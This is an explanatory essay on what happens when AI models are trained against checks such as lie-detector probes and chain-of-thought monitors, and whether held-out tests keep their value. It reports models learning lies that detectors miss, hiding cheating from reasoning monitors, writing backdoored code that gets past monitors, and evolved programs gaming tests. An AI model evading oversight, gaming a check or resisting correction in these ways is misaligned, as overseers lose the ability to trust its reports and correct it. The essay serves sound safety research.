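One objection is that a desire to finish the job would eventually drive out a desire for honesty that got in its way. Byrnes answers with a mathematical example. Suppose an agent values A × B, where A is its progress on the design and B is its honesty towards its supervisors, and each hour of work adds one unit to either A or B. With ten hours, it does best by spending five on each, for a score of 25. Nine hours on the design and one on honesty would score only 9. If somebody offered to remove its desire for honesty, it would refuse, because it would predict that B would fall to zero and the whole score would then be zero.

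An agent that added the two quantities would instead spend all ten hours on the design if it valued an hour of design work slightly more than an hour of honesty. The example shows that an agent can balance two competing desires, but not that training would produce such an agent.

Byrnes does not know how to give a system a desire that it endorses. Designers could punish the system for deceptive motives and reward it for helpful ones, but he says this might or might not work. He points out that almost everyone finds ice cream rewarding, yet some people embrace their desire for it while others see it as an urge to resist.

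He does describe how an endorsed desire could arise. A person who touches a hot stove comes to dislike the thought of touching it. Wanting to touch it makes touching it more likely, so the person may also come to dislike the thought of wanting to. This would be a desire about one's own desires, and a system that learned from punishment might acquire a similar one about deception.

Another commenter, who was partly trying to argue as Soares would, doubted that the stove was a good comparison, because touching a stove is a single recognisable act, while deception takes many forms. Designers would reward progress on the task and penalise whatever their crude detectors picked up, so the system would acquire a strong goal and a collection of reflexes. To turn the reflexes into a value, it would have to notice them and work out what they were for, as the system in the story begins to do. By then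 it might treat them as obstacles to its goal.

Byrnes partly agreed. He thought rewards might be better than punishments at producing desires the system endorses, because a system that dislikes the idea of deception may also dislike thinking about whether its own plans are deceptive. He also noted that punishing deception punishes getting caught. He called the plan bad and hoped for something better, but didn't think the plan was certain to fail.

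Soares had given much of his answer in a footnote to the essay, replying to Xu's point that most people who want honest AI systems hope to train them to report their internal workings faithfully, rather than just penalise deception. Soares replied that shallow training of this kind does not produce honesty that keeps up with a system's abilities. In his view, such a system would understand its own workings well enough but wouldn't care about reporting them, and making it care deeply is difficult. Byrnes could still be right that a system which did care would be safe, but they disagree about whether any known training method could produce one.

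One reader thought the sceptics' argument ruled out too much. Language models learned to write poetry even though nobody can define it, so they may be able to learn other vague concepts. The reply was that misjudging what counts as deception may be dangerous in a capable system, unlike misjudging what counts as a poem, which is harmless. Such mistakes matter less if the system values honesty because, like Turner's agents, it would not be searching for exceptions.

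Endorsement would also make some mistakes harder to correct. A commenter worried that a system with its own firm idea of helpfulness, when told to stop, might reply that it had thought about it and disagreed. Byrnes accepted that almost any endorsed desire carries this risk unless it includes a desire to accept correction. Even then, the system might accept changes to that desire only if its designers had already got it right, although he thought this was an oversimplification. An imposed check avoids the problem as long as the system can't get round it.

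### What a solution would have to track

A case from 2000 shows that a process can defeat a check without thinking. The computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying simulated organisms that evolved, and he wanted to limit how fast they copied themselves. After each mutation, his program measured the new organism's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the organism if it copied faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop copying themselves during the test and start again afterwards. When Ofria made the test harder to recognise, they began speeding up at random, so some of them passed.

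Ofria's organisms had no thoughts, so a tool for reading thoughts would not have helped him. However, they evolved over many generations, so the case is weak evidence of how often a trained reasoner would get round a check on its thoughts. Ofria eventually succeeded by checking the behaviour he cared about directly. He monitored the organisms as they lived and removed any that began to copy themselves faster than their ancestors.

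A later essay on Soares's problem uses this case to work out what a solution would have to track. People care whether anyone is deceived, so a process that selects only against deceptive thoughts can miss deception that happens without them. A system that tries one approach after another may find such a way to deceive people. According to the essay, Ofria's remedy would probably not be enough for an advanced AI system, because people might notice the harm too late to stop it, and they can't work out every long-term consequence of what a more capable system does.

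The essay therefore proposes giving the system the goal of not deceiving people. The system in the laboratory could have understood how its schedule would affect the reviewers, but nothing led it to consider this. With the right goal, it would have a reason to, and whether it avoided accidental deception would depend on its ability. A commenter on *Deep Deceptiveness* had similarly suggested that, because deception is a relation between a system and a person, the system could treat it as a bad consequence and avoid it through ordinary planning, as it would avoid breaking equipment.

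To instil such a goal, the essay suggests learning how systems of this type represent their objectives, then finding a particular system's objective and translating it into terms people understand. Designers could then train the system towards an objective they approve of. This would be better than steering it away from objectives that look bad, because there are probably more dangerous objectives than people can detect. One reader pointed out, and the author agreed, that designers who could do all this would not need to worry about deception in particular, because their system would already share their goals. The translated objective would also be a check that feeds the reward, and the plan relies on it staying accurate while designers train on it.

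## What training does to a check that feeds the reward

When a company adds the checker's verdict to the planner's reward, the planner gets the same reward for making harmful plans harder to detect as for no longer proposing them, which is what the company hopes for.

### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, described the problem in 2022 in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to be lethal. Training a system against a detector of bad thoughts, he writes, produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability," he concludes. (Interpretability is the degree to which people can work out what a network is doing internally.)

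Suppose 20 per cent of the planner's proposals are harmful, the checker catches 90 per cent of these, and each one it catches costs the planner 20 points of reward. The average penalty per plan is

0.2 × 0.9 × 20 = 3.6

The planner can halve this by proposing half as many harmful plans, or by proposing just as many and getting caught half as often. The training algorithm receives only the reward, which is 1.8 points higher in both cases.

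A planner can gain more reward by getting caught less often than by proposing fewer harmful plans. Suppose each harmful plan earns 6 points more than a harmless one, before penalties, because it saves more money. At first, harmful plans lower the planner's average reward by 2.4 points, because they add 1.2 points for extra savings but lose 3.6 in penalties. Proposing half as many would reduce the loss to 1.2 points. Getting caught half as often would reduce it to 0.6, because the planner would keep all the points for extra savings. If the checker's catch rate falls below 30 per cent, harmful plans raise the average reward, and training makes them more common.

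False alarms also weaken the penalty. If the checker also flagged 60 per cent of harmless plans, a harmful plan would receive only 6 more penalty points than a harmless one, and its extra savings would cancel out the difference.

Each change also reduces what the planner gains from the other. Once harmful plans are down to 1 in 100, escaping the checker completely would gain the planner only 0.18 points per plan instead of 3.6. But if detection falls to 30 per cent first, the planner gains nothing by producing fewer harmful plans. The outcome can therefore depend heavily on which change training reaches first.

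### Selection without intent

All of this can happen without the planner wanting to escape the checker. Charles Ofria's simulated organisms had no wants, yet they evolved to get through his test of their copying rate. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who work with simulated evolution, explains how. Ofria's test gave the organisms the same inputs every time. Mutants that happened to stop copying when they received those inputs survived and passed the trait on.

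After Ofria randomised the inputs, an organism that sped up its copying only half the time had an even chance of passing the test. The program tested organisms only when they mutated, so a lineage that passed once could keep its advantage for many generations. If the advantage made it grow 10 per cent faster each generation, it would make up for a 50 per cent loss in just over seven generations.

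According to a commenter on *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception*, Ofria's final remedy worked because it ran automatically in the ordinary environment, so there was no untested place where fast copying could give an advantage.

Selection can disable a check by accident. GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by simulated evolution, scored its candidates by comparing their output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring program then gave every candidate full marks.

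### What decides which change a system learns

Training moves a network's weights in small steps, so it tends to find whichever reward-raising change is closest to what the planner already does. If the planner already proposes harmless plans that save almost as much as the harmful ones, a small shift towards those plans is enough to raise the reward. A small shift can also be enough when the planner already describes harmful plans in many ways and the checker misses some of those descriptions, because the planner only has to use them more often.

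Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, measured how the outcome depends on the check and on the training. They built a set of 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer, and trained a lie detector on the activations of a language model. They simulated people who prefer a deceptive answer unless the detector flags it. A truthful answer earned 1 point, an undetected lie 2, and a detected lie −1.

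If the detector catches a share d of lies, a model that lies at random earns an average of 2 − 3d points per lie, so telling the truth earns more once d exceeds one third. But when Cundy and Gleave trained models with a form of reinforcement learning, deception rates exceeded 85 per cent whenever the detector caught fewer than about 70 per cent of lies. The models mostly told lies that the detector missed, which is the only way lying could have earned more than the truth at detection rates above one third.

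The training method made a large difference. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question and learns which score well, so it can discover answers that get past the detector. Cundy and Gleave also used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on fixed pairs of answers that it did not write. A model trained this way had much less opportunity to discover such answers, and it lied less than 25 per cent of the time at realistic detection rates.

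A limit on how far training could move the model also affected how often it lied. With a detector that caught about 70 per cent of lies, a weak limit led to undetected lies in about 90 per cent of answers, while a strong enough limit brought lying close to zero. With a detector that caught about 90 per cent, the limit made much less difference. The limit protects against lying only if the model starts out honest, because it works by keeping the model close to its starting point.

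These models could get past the detector only by changing what they wrote, because it read the original model's activations, not theirs. Many of the lies it missed still scored as more suspicious than truthful answers did, so a stricter threshold would have caught more of them but also raised more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave do not know how their results would change with larger models. Detectors tend to be more accurate on larger models, but a larger model may also learn from fewer examples of a successful lie.

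### Rewards for answers and rewards for reasoning

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising a model when a monitor flagged its chain of thought reduced its cheating somewhat, but that almost all the remaining cheating escaped the monitor. In other experiments, models under similar pressure went on reasoning openly. Max Kaufmann, David Lindner, Roland Zimmermann and Rohin Shah proposed an explanation for the difference in 2026. They split the reward into two terms:

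R = R(output) + R(reasoning)

The output term depends only on the final answer, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests, so the model has to perform whatever computation leads to a good answer. The reasoning term depends only on the text of the chain of thought, such as whether a monitor objects to it, and the model can earn it just by writing text that scores well. The framework assumes that the chain of thought starts out as a fair account of the computation, because current models reason in ordinary language and usually write down the important steps of a hard problem.

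Whether they stay that way depends on how the two terms interact. The table shows the three possibilities for a planner whose output reward comes from predicted savings.

| Relation between the terms | What it means | Example | Predicted effect on monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| In conflict | Text that scores well cannot describe the computation that the output term rewards | A penalty for notes that mention injuries, when dangerous plans save the most | Worse |
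| Orthogonal | Some text scores well and also describes that computation | A bonus for writing the notes in capital letters | None |
| Aligned | Writing text that scores well makes the model do computation that improves its answer | A bonus for sound steps in a cost estimate | Better |

Whether a penalty on reasoning does damage can therefore depend on the rest of the reward. Suppose the company deducted the full cost of injuries from the savings. The best plans would then be safe, and the planner could describe them completely without mentioning an injury, so the penalty for mentioning injuries would no longer conflict with the rest of the reward.

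The researchers tested the framework on two tasks. In one, a model tracked a series of coin flips and reported the final state, while a monitor looked for reasoning about the coin. In the other, the model wrote code with a backdoor, a hidden way into a program, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. The researchers used the framework to classify each pair of rewards, then trained models on that pair. They used both ordinary reinforcement learning and a version in which a model learns from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed.

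The monitor's ability to detect what the model was doing collapsed under rewards the framework classed as conflicting and stayed high under the others. This supports the prediction that orthogonal and aligned rewards do not harm monitoring, but is weaker evidence that aligned rewards improve it. One conflicting reward on the coin task was a length penalty, which left the model no room to explain its reasoning clearly. A developer might add such a penalty just to reduce computing costs, without intending to affect the monitor.

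Conflicting rewards were also much harder to optimize than the others. Models have a strong tendency to reason openly, and overcoming that tendency took a lot of training pressure. This may be why some earlier experiments found no hiding even though the reward favoured it. So if the reasoning stays clear in a short training run, that is weak evidence that a longer run would be safe.

To use the framework, developers must know what kind of computation the output term rewards. That is easy with coin flips, but in a large collection of programming tasks, some tests may have loopholes that nobody has found. A developer who believes that only honest work passes the tests could wrongly class a penalty for talking about cheating as harmless. The framework also covers only tasks for which the model needs its written reasoning. If the model can work out a harmful step without writing anything down,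 the text may never have revealed that step.

### Training on a network's activations

A probe reads activations instead of words, so it might reward a change in how a model arrives at its answer. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) tried this on Gemma-3-1B, a small language model that often wrote abusive replies to abusive online comments. They trained each probe on 500 replies that a text classifier had labelled toxic or harmless, then used the probes in two ways.

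In preference training, the original model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments. A probe picked out the most and least toxic replies to each comment, and training taught the model to prefer the less toxic one. In fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate toxic comments, as it might if a developer trained it on unfiltered social media posts. Its training objective included a penalty equal to the probe's estimate of toxicity. The algorithm could work backwards through the probe to calculate which changes to the activations would reduce the penalty.

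The table shows how often the resulting models wrote toxic replies and how well probes could still detect toxicity. A probe that always rated toxic replies above harmless ones would score 1, and guessing would score 0.5. Training did not use the held-out probes, and Wehner and Fritz trained the new probes on the finished models. Before training, 22 or 23 per cent of replies were toxic.

| Training | Toxic replies | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | New probes |
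|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Preference training with probes reduced toxicity by more than a third, and the probes still worked afterward. The largest loss of accuracy came from the text classifier, which did not use the activations. Fine-tuning against one probe produced slight evasion, as that probe scored 0.942, compared with 0.974 without a penalty. A new probe scored 0.973, so the model still represented toxicity in a form a simple probe could detect.

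The lack of evasion in preference training may simply be because the probe chose among replies from the original model before training began. The activations of the model in training never affected its reward, so changing them to fool the probe would not have increased it. Fine-tuning did reward such changes, and there the probe lost some accuracy. Wehner and Fritz suggest a less simple explanation, that preference training encourages a model to keep the features a probe relies on because the model has to tell good replies from bad ones.

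The differences in toxicity are uncertain. Each result comes from a single training run and a test on 100 comments, so the gap between 38 and 35 per cent is three replies.

Toxicity is also an easy case because a person can read the replies and see whether the model has become more polite when a probe's readings fall. With a lie detector, reading the answers may not reveal whether the model has become more honest or better at lying. The preference training also didn't reward toxicity, so the model lost no reward by giving it up, whereas a successful lie can earn a high reward. Even for toxicity, Wehner and Fritz could not tell whether the model had stopped representing toxic thoughts or had only stopped expressing them.

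In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) tackled a harder problem, reducing hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) in the model Gemma-3-12B. Their probes find factual claims in the model's long answers and estimate which ones are false. When the probes flag a claim, the model must stand by it, withdraw it or correct it. Other probes then grade the withdrawals and corrections, and training rewards the model for good grades. The researchers trained the probes to imitate the verdicts of a larger model that could search the web. Running the probes cost about 90 times less than using that larger model.

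The whole system hallucinated 58 per cent less than the original model when it chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no training, the original model hallucinated roughly 31 per cent less, so training against the probes accounts for only part of the improvement.

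There was little sign that the model had learned to fool the probes. It made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it had not simply become vaguer. Evasion was difficult because the probes used activations from a frozen copy of the original model as it processed each correction, and training could not change that copy. The model could fool the probes only by writing text that produced misleading activations in the copy, and separate scores for clarity and relevance ruled out some of the stranger texts that might have worked.

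Prasad and colleagues conclude that the model found it easier to learn to make good corrections than to evade the probes, and they accept that more optimization might reverse this. Their evaluation used the same larger model and tools that supplied the probes' training labels. They checked samples by hand, but if the larger model made a systematic mistake, the probes could have learned it and the evaluation could have missed it.

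### Frozen and retrained probes

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, argued in 2026 that people should study this kind of training rather than treat it as forbidden, as some do to save probes for held-out checks. All training, he points out, optimizes some proxy for good behaviour. Developers accept this for a model's outputs, worry about it for the chain of thought and mostly ignore the internals. Nanda sees no fundamental reason why optimizing outputs should be acceptable but optimizing internals should not. Internals may even make it easier to specify some goals, such as behaving well for the right reasons and not just because somebody is watching.

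He does not claim that the practice is safe. A penalty favours changes that get around the probe, but training usually finds whichever solution is easiest to learn. The probe has to be extremely robust if breaking it is the only way to do well on the task. But if good behaviour would also do well, the probe only has to be harder to break than good behaviour is to learn. This is a much weaker requirement, and it fits the results with factual corrections.

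Nanda was more worried about probes that developers retrain during training, for example every 100 steps. A model can get past a frozen probe by moving its activations across one fixed boundary, and a new probe trained afterwards will probably still work. If developers keep retraining the probe, the model might end up with representations that no simple probe can read. He also expected retraining to make the penalty more effective, which would tempt developers to use it despite the risk.

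*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested both frozen probes and probes updated after each change to the model. The researchers started with two language models that complied with harmful requests and trained them with a penalty for activations on the harmful side of a probe's boundary. With frozen probes, the penalty fell to zero, but harmful compliance stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. With updated probes, harmful compliance fell substantially. On a third model, a single simple probe, also updated during training, raised a measure of honesty under pressure from 0.47 to 0.63, and the best set of updated probes raised it to 0.75.

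Nanda was therefore right about effectiveness, but the damage he feared did not appear. New probes trained on the finished models scored between 0.85 and 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models. For dishonesty they scored 0.98 or 0.99, compared with 0.99. New probes also detected harmfulness in the models that had evaded frozen probes.

These scores come from labelled examples that predate the training. They show that the models still distinguished harmful text from harmless text, which is easier to establish than whether a probe would catch a model hiding something of its own. Behaviour also improved, but not quite in the way a developer would want. The models almost never refused a harmful request openly. They often treated it as a question about something innocent or produced broken text, although the honesty-trained model's answers stayed coherent. All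 three models were fairly small, and the researchers leave open what stronger optimization would do.

Training's effect on a probe may depend heavily on whether the algorithm can work backwards through the probe, as it could in this experiment. If so, the algorithm can calculate directly how to change the activations to lower the probe's reading. If it receives only a score for each answer, the model has to produce an evasive answer before the algorithm can reinforce it. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a finding that a probe made before training stays largely reliable when its score feeds the reward, as long as the algorithm cannot work backwards through it.

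One of Nanda's critics expected the opposite. He argued that backpropagating through a probe would probably break only that probe, while reinforcement learning might teach a model to think in ways that set off fewer probes of any kind. The reply was that a typical reward model resembles a probe on a network's last layer, and developers have trained language models against reward models for years without any obvious harm to interpretability. This is somewhat reassuring, but reward models usually score how good an answer is, and training puts less pressure on a model to hide that than to hide a lie.

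Probes can also lose accuracy when nothing rewards the model for evading them. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model during ordinary reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The accuracy of a probe fitted before training and then frozen fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the accuracy of a probe refitted at each stage fell only to 0.792. Part of the frozen probe's drop therefore came from changes in the model's representations after the probe was fitted.

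A probe may also have measured the wrong thing from the start. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) discusses lie-detecting probes that did worse than chance after training that never targeted them. Concluding that such a model has learned to hide what it knows assumes that the probe was detecting truth and not something that usually went along with it. If the chemical company's probe stopped working after training, the company could train a second copy of the planner on savings alone, without the penalty. If the old probe failed just as badly on that copy, the penalty would probably not be to blame.

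## Keeping a check in reserve

Training a second planner without the penalty is an expensive way to find out whether a probe still works. The chemical company could instead set aside a check from the start and use it only to judge the finished planner. For example, it might train the planner on savings and the checker's verdicts, and run a deception probe only after training. Training could still change what the probe measures, but the reward would not favour a planner that evades it.

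### The rule against training on inspection techniques

Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) argues that developers may train a model on its final output, but never on the method it used to get there, or on any technique they use to analyse that method. Mowshowitz reasons that developers need these techniques to find out when the model is misbehaving. If they train on one, he argues, the model learns to defeat it, and they can no longer see the model's thinking where they most need to.

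Training on outputs is permitted because developers have to train on something, and because a model's reasoning can reveal what its outputs don't. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a chain of thought may contain information that training rewards outputs for not displaying, such as an intent to misbehave. A planner that loses reward for admitting a dangerous shortcut in its final report will stop admitting it there. But it may still mention the shortcut in its notes if nobody penalises them, and a monitor that reads the notes can block the plan or send it to a person.

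After experimenting with penalties on reasoning, OpenAI recommended against putting strong optimization pressure on the reasoning of its most advanced models. Mowshowitz welcomed the recommendation but expects developers to find it hard to follow. A penalty makes a model look better immediately, while much of the long-term harm falls on other people. Reasoning also costs money, which tempts developers to shorten it, and users like to read it, which gives developers a reason to train it to be presentable. To avoid that training, he suggests that the model first decide, in a short hidden note, whether its reasoning will be safe to show. If not, the system can hide or summarise the reasoning without training the model to write it differently.

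Obeying the rule doesn't guarantee that the check will work. Mowshowitz quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who worries that people treat it as a panacea. Hubinger says a sufficiently smart deceptive model could leave its deception out of its reasoning, even if nobody had trained on that reasoning.

### Discarding failures and starting again

Suppose the held-out probe flags the finished planner as deceptive. The company could add the probe's result to the reward and continue training, or it could discard the planner and train another by a different method. Matt MacDermott argues that the second option differs in kind from the first and is not just a slower version of it, using an example that *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* retells.

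Developers have a list of ideas for training an aligned model, but only 10 per cent of the ideas work. They also have a test, which 90 per cent of aligned models pass and 90 per cent of misaligned models fail. But the test is easy to circumvent, because every misaligned model that fails it has almost the same weights as another misaligned model that passes.

If the developers add a penalty for failing the test, an idea that would have produced a misaligned model that fails will probably now produce a similar misaligned model that passes. Nearly every model then passes, and about 10 per cent of them are aligned, as before. MacDermott considers this outcome likely but does not claim to prove it, since a penalty could also change training in other ways.

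Now suppose the developers leave the test out of training, discard any model that fails, and draw another idea at random. Out of 100 ideas, 10 give aligned models, of which 9 pass. The other 90 give misaligned models, of which 9 also pass. Half of the models that pass are therefore aligned. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of aligned models ÷ pass rate of misaligned models)

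The odds before the test are 1 to 9. The ratio in brackets, called the likelihood ratio, is 90 ÷ 10, or 9, so the odds after a pass are 1 to 1. The test keeps its value because discarding a model doesn't push its weights towards those of a similar model that passes. But the developers have to discard most of the models they train. Only 18 ideas in 100 produce a model that passes, so they will have to train between five and six models on average to get one.

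MacDermott illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Both use the same test, translating one sentence. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate it, and the first to succeed does speak French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, and the first person to walk past gets a translation from a chatbot.

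Keeping a test in reserve can help only a little. MacDermott accepts that if only 1 per cent of ideas work, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2 per cent chance of being aligned. Keeping the test in reserve doubles the chance of success, but the developers will still almost certainly end up with a misaligned model.

### Ideas that fail together

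The 50 per cent figure depends on the attempts being independent. One commenter on MacDermott's argument objected that real training ideas are likely to succeed or fail together, because many will work if alignment turns out to be easy and almost none will if it turns out to be hard.

In the extreme case, there is a 10 per cent chance that every idea works and a 90 per cent chance that none does. If the first model passes, the chance that it is aligned is still 50 per cent. But if the first model fails and the second passes, the chance is only 10 per cent, because the failure cancels out the pass. If the pass comes after two failures, the chance is about 1 per cent. Developers who keep trying ideas until a model passes will eventually get a pass, and nine times out of ten that model will be misaligned. They can't judge a pass without counting the failures that came before it.

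Money limits the method too. In an example from a 2025 reply to MacDermott, each training run costs 10 billion dollars, and an organisation might be willing to throw away several. If each run has an 18 per cent chance of passing, the chance that three in a row fail is 55 per cent. An organisation that can afford only three would then have to release nothing or release a model that failed. In MacDermott's original example, a model that failed has about a 1 per cent chance of being aligned.

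### Adding a second test

Developers can also make a pass more convincing by requiring a second one. Suppose they have another test with the same pass rates as the first, and the two are independent: once you know whether a model is aligned, knowing its result on one test doesn't help you predict its result on the other. About 8 of the 9 aligned models that passed the first test also pass the second, compared with about 1 of the 9 misaligned ones. A model that passes both tests therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being aligned, up from 50 per cent after the first.

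If every model gets the same result on both tests, the second adds nothing, and the chance that a model passing both is aligned stays at 50 per cent. Most pairs would fall in between. If the second test catches half of the misaligned models that got past the first and passes 90 per cent of the aligned ones, the chance rises to 64 per cent.

The tests should miss different things. Two probes trained on the same examples of lying may both miss a kind of lie that the examples leave out. At the chemical company, a probe and an inspector who takes samples from the river are less likely to miss the same things, because the sample doesn't depend on anything inside the planner. Independence is hard to test, though. Two independent tests would both miss only about one misaligned model in a hundred, so researchers would need a large collection of models they already knew to be misaligned.

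### How repeated use brings a check back into the loop

A company that discards a planner normally tries to find out what went wrong. Its engineers read the probe's results, change the training data, train a new planner and run the probe again. As Schulz warned, this cycle puts optimization pressure on the probe even though its results never enter the reward.

Suppose that after many rounds of this, the engineers have adapted their ideas to the test so well that half of all misaligned models pass it, while the share of ideas that work is still 10 per cent. Out of 100 ideas, 9 aligned models and 45 misaligned ones now pass, so the chance that a passing model is aligned has fallen from 50 per cent to about 17 per cent. This would look like progress to the engineers, because the share of models that pass has tripled, from 18 per cent to 54 per cent.

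Mowshowitz quotes a short fable by the researcher known as Davidad, in which Frog puts the chain of thought in a box that training can't reach and says there will be no more optimization pressure on it. Toad replies that there is still selection pressure. Mowshowitz also quotes OpenAI raising the same worry about fixing only the training-task loopholes that a chain-of-thought monitor had found. OpenAI called this pressure very slight and said it had found no evidence of the effect so far.

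Experience from the rest of machine learning is fairly reassuring. Developers routinely hold back some data for validation and use models' scores on it to compare them and decide what to try next. This can produce a model that does well on the validation data by luck, but MacDermott points out that in practice this is much less of a problem than the same effect on training data. The comparison may overstate how well this works for a misalignment test, because harmful plans that a probe misses may save the company money, while an image classifier gets no extra reward for mistakes that the validation data miss.

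The company could slow the loss by giving its engineers less to adapt to. A separate team might run the probe and report only whether the planner passed, not which plans the probe flagged. The company could also save one test for a single use, just before release. But engineers who know only that a planner failed will find it harder to work out why.

### Dividing checks between training and evaluation

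The 2025 reply disputes the idea that a check belongs either to training or to evaluation. Almost everything in an ordinary training objective correlates somewhat with alignment, so developers already train on many proxies for it, knowingly or not. The reply accepts that training on a proxy usually makes it a worse test. But the chance of ending up with an aligned model depends on both the share of trained models that are aligned and the quality of the test, and training on a proxy may raise that share enough to outweigh the damage to the test.

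In the example of the engineers who adapted to the test, misaligned models now pass half the time, so the likelihood ratio has dropped from 9 to 1.8. If the engineers have also learned which ideas were bad, and 50 per cent of their ideas now work, 64 per cent of passing models are aligned, up from 50 per cent originally. This share is higher than it was originally as long as more than about 36 per cent of their ideas work. But the pass rate rises whether the engineers have found better ideas or only ways past the test, so they need other evidence to know which has happened.

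A weak model may be unable to fake a test that a stronger one could easily fake. According to the reply, if a model's values also become harder to change during training, it could make sense to train on the test early, while passing it still requires the right values. The test would then be useless at the end of training, but more of the finished models might be aligned.

Some proxies do harm even when developers only use them to choose between models. The reply suggests that the number of mistakes a model confesses might be such a proxy, because a mostly aligned model admits its small mistakes while a deceptive one admits nothing. If 50 per cent of aligned models and 90 per cent of misaligned ones passed a test based on this count, choosing only models that passed would lower the chance that the chosen model is aligned from 10 per cent to about 6 per cent.

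*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, published in 2026, proposes that developers train on some of their proxies and keep the rest for evaluation. A model trained on a proxy will usually score well on it whether or not the model is aligned, so developers learn little by applying that proxy again. A proxy kept for evaluation can still catch what the first one missed, provided the two don't fail in the same cases.

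Suppose the developers have three independent tests, each as good as MacDermott's, to divide between training and evaluation. Training on a test raises the share of ideas that work by 20 percentage points. It also makes that test useless for evaluation but leaves the others unaffected.

| Tests used in training | Tests held out | Ideas that work | Models trained per pass | Chance that a passing model is aligned |
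|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10% | about 14 | 99% |
| 1 | 2 | 30% | 4 | 97% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 2 | 90% |
| 3 | 0 | 70% | 1 | 70% |

With these invented numbers, putting one test into training saves nearly ten training runs for each pass and lowers confidence by less than two percentage points, while adding the last test saves one run and lowers confidence by 20 points. But these figures hold only if training on one test does not weaken the others. If it also taught misaligned models to pass each of the remaining two half the time, the 97 per cent in the table's second row would fall to 58 per cent.

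The 2026 essay goes further than dividing the tests equally. Its author tentatively thinks developers should use some proxies in training, maybe many, and that with enough variety they might be able to train on all of them. In an Anthropic experiment, researchers rewarded a model for writing code with hidden flaws that got past a monitor. When they trained it against only an output monitor or only a reasoning monitor, it learned to use its reasoning to get past that monitor. When they trained it against both, reasoning no longer helped it succeed without setting off the reasoning monitor. This supports the view that varied checks are hard to evade together. But the experiment used one fairly old model, and a model that can't evade two monitors might learn to with more training.

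When a held-out check finds a problem, the essay suggests training the model to follow a principle rather than penalising the flagged behaviour directly. This involves having a language model describe the misbehaviour at several levels of generality, then turning the description into the principle used for training. The method is meant to also discourage versions of the behaviour that the check would have missed. The essay gives reasons to expect this but does not test it directly.

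Another proposal is to hold back a copy of the model instead of a check. Developers would finish all other training, save a copy, and only then train the model on their inspection techniques, once. They would evaluate the saved copy and assume that the final version's intentions are no worse. Since no further training would follow, the model could not be trained into new ways of hiding any bad behaviour that survived. The proposal's author has doubts, partly because it only works if a company that catches the saved copy misbehaving is willing to shut down both versions.

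### What counts as held out

Training on something similar to a check can compromise the check, even if the check itself stays out of the reward. Bronson Schoen and Neel Nanda discussed this in a 2026 exchange about training on a model's internals, which Nanda had defended as a research topic.

Schoen argued that the case against training on a model's internals rests on having a held-out detector. A model's internal computation produces its reasoning, which leads to its output. Developers who train on the output can still check the reasoning, and if they distrust the reasoning, they can check the internals. If they train on the internals and the bad behaviour disappears, they have no earlier stage to check, and the obvious worry is that training has hidden the behaviour rather than removed it.

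Nanda replied that this argument relied heavily on the term "held out detector". Interpretability is a collection of tools, and training may break some but not others. If simple probes fail, more complicated ones may still work. If those fail too, developers might use activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A probe for one concept may also keep working after a probe for another has failed. He acknowledged that all of these tools might be fragile, but he didn't want researchers to abandon the subject because of an untested assumption.

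Nanda thinks one probe can be held out while a model is trained against another, and that the held-out probe's value depends on how closely the two probes' failures are correlated. Experiments in which new probes still worked on models trained against old ones give him some support, at least for small models. Schoen's difficulty remains, because a company needs to know which tools still work after training before it relies on one. It can test a probe on labelled examples of known lies, but it has no labels for the lies it most wants to catch.

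Schoen and Nanda also disagreed about who should bear the burden of proof. Schoen expects AI companies to adopt any technique that is useful enough unless someone has already shown that it leads models to hide their behaviour, and he thinks this puts the burden on the wrong side. He pointed out that Anthropic had originally trained on its models' chains of thought, and that it took a paper from OpenAI to make the case against doing so. Nanda answered that outside researchers could easily run the necessary experiments. But he thought critics would have to show not only hiding but also that the technique had failed at its purpose or had broken a tool that people needed.

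In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda doubts that interpretability is good enough yet to serve as the final test. He says there are no lie detectors he trusts, and he regards the uses Anthropic reports in its safety documents as experimental. If he is right, developers who train on internals today give up less than Mowshowitz's rule suggests. They may still be giving up a test that would have become valuable later, when models are more capable and tools are better.

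### What developers do

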